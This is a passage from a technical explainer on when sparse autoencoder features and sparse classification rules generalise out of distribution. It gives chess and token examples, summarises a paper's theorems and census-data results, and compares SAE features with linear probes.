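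**The feature had been tracking something else.** Two properties that always occur together in training can occur separately later, as check and the plus sign did in ChessGPT. In a milder example from Zhang and colleagues' Gemma experiments, the feature that best covered tokens starting with B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for what it detects scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the task, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The feature seems to detect a letter near the start of a token, and the original test data contained too few cases to reveal the difference.

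**The SAE has no feature for the new content.** An SAE trained only on chess openings may lack a feature for a king in the middle of the board, because its training data may contain no such positions. Similarly, an SAE trained on text generated by the network may lack features for anything the network rarely generates. The gap can be hard to notice in a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active however poorly they fit. Karmacharya and colleagues' SAEs kept 128 or 384 of their 2,048 features active for every image, which may be one reason the labels fitted unfamiliar images less well.

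These causes need different remedies. A new threshold can't help if the feature was tracking the plus sign, and retraining the SAE can't recover information that the network has lost. For a board game, the simplest first step is to plot the encoder's responses, before any threshold, to unfamiliar positions with the property. If these are still clearly higher than the responses to positions without the property, the threshold or the competition is probably the cause. If the two groups overlap completely, the cause lies elsewhere, and the probe tests described earlier can help find it.

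### When does a sparse rule transfer?

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a simple rule learned from one distribution must work on another. Their paper is about classifiers in general, not SAEs, and they use "sparse" differently. An SAE's code is sparse because few features are active on each input, whereas a rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ coordinates across all inputs.

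Let $f$ be the true rule and $h$ a learned rule that fits every training example, with both rules $k$-sparse. Let $A$ be the set of coordinates that either rule uses. If the training and test distributions are the same on $A$, they can differ in any way on the other coordinates. The number of training examples needed is

$$m \ge C\, \frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon} \log \frac{1}{\delta \epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that rules on $k$ coordinates can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every such $h$ is then wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of test inputs.

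Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree depends only on the coordinates in $A$. If those coordinates have the same distribution in training and testing, the error rate is also the same, so the standard result for data from the training distribution applies.

The set $A$ must include the coordinates the learned rule uses, not just those the true rule uses. Suppose the true answer is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The rule "$x_1$ or $x_2$, but not both" makes no mistakes in training. If $x_2$ is always 1 at test time, the rule is always wrong, even if $x_1$ has the same distribution as before.

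A second theorem requires only that the training and test distributions overlap. For some $r$ between 0 and 1, any event on $A$ with a test probability of at least $\epsilon$ must have at least $r$ times that probability in training. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of roughly $1/r$.

A feature might respond to "the white king is on e1" when researchers want to detect "White may still castle". In a set of endgames, the king might be on e1 without castling rights in 10% of positions. If this happened in 0.1% of the training positions, $r$ could be at most 0.01, and the theorem would require at least 100 times as many examples. If it never happened in training, the theorem would guarantee nothing, because no training example could distinguish the two properties.

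Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the idea by training a logistic regression on census data from California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then testing it on data from Texas. They varied how many of 711 columns of data the regression used.

| Columns used, on average | Accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
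| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 barely changed performance in California but lowered it by more than nine points in Texas. Using too few columns also lowered performance. Aaronson and colleagues present this only as an association, since they measured how much individual columns shifted, not whether the joint overlap condition held.

By the theorem, SAEs have a clear advantage in how little labelled data they need. Under the paper's bound, a rule that picks one of 131,072 features and a threshold has a VC dimension of at most about 122. A linear classifier on a 2,304-dimensional activation vector has a VC dimension of 2,305, so it may need many more labels.

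The advantage in transfer is less clear. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few coordinates. A linear probe and a ReLU feature each depend on a single direction in activation space, so this version favours neither. It helps a TopK feature less, because whether that feature fires depends on the responses of all the competing features. Their encoder vectors will usually span the whole activation space, so the condition would cover every direction.

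These theorems also assume that a perfect rule exists within the class. When it doesn't, Aaronson and colleagues bound the test error by

$$\frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \epsilon$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest possible training error and $\lambda$ is the lowest possible sum of training and test error for a single rule. The best single features for answerability were wrong on about 20% of SQuAD questions. Taking that as $\mathrm{opt}$, $\lambda$ is at least 20% as well, so the bound is at least 40% even with perfect overlap. Guessing on a balanced dataset would be wrong 50% of the time. For a linear probe with a 10% error on SQuAD, the bound could be as low as 20%. Actual errors can be far below these limits, as they were for some features on the equations, but the theorem doesn't predict which features those will be.
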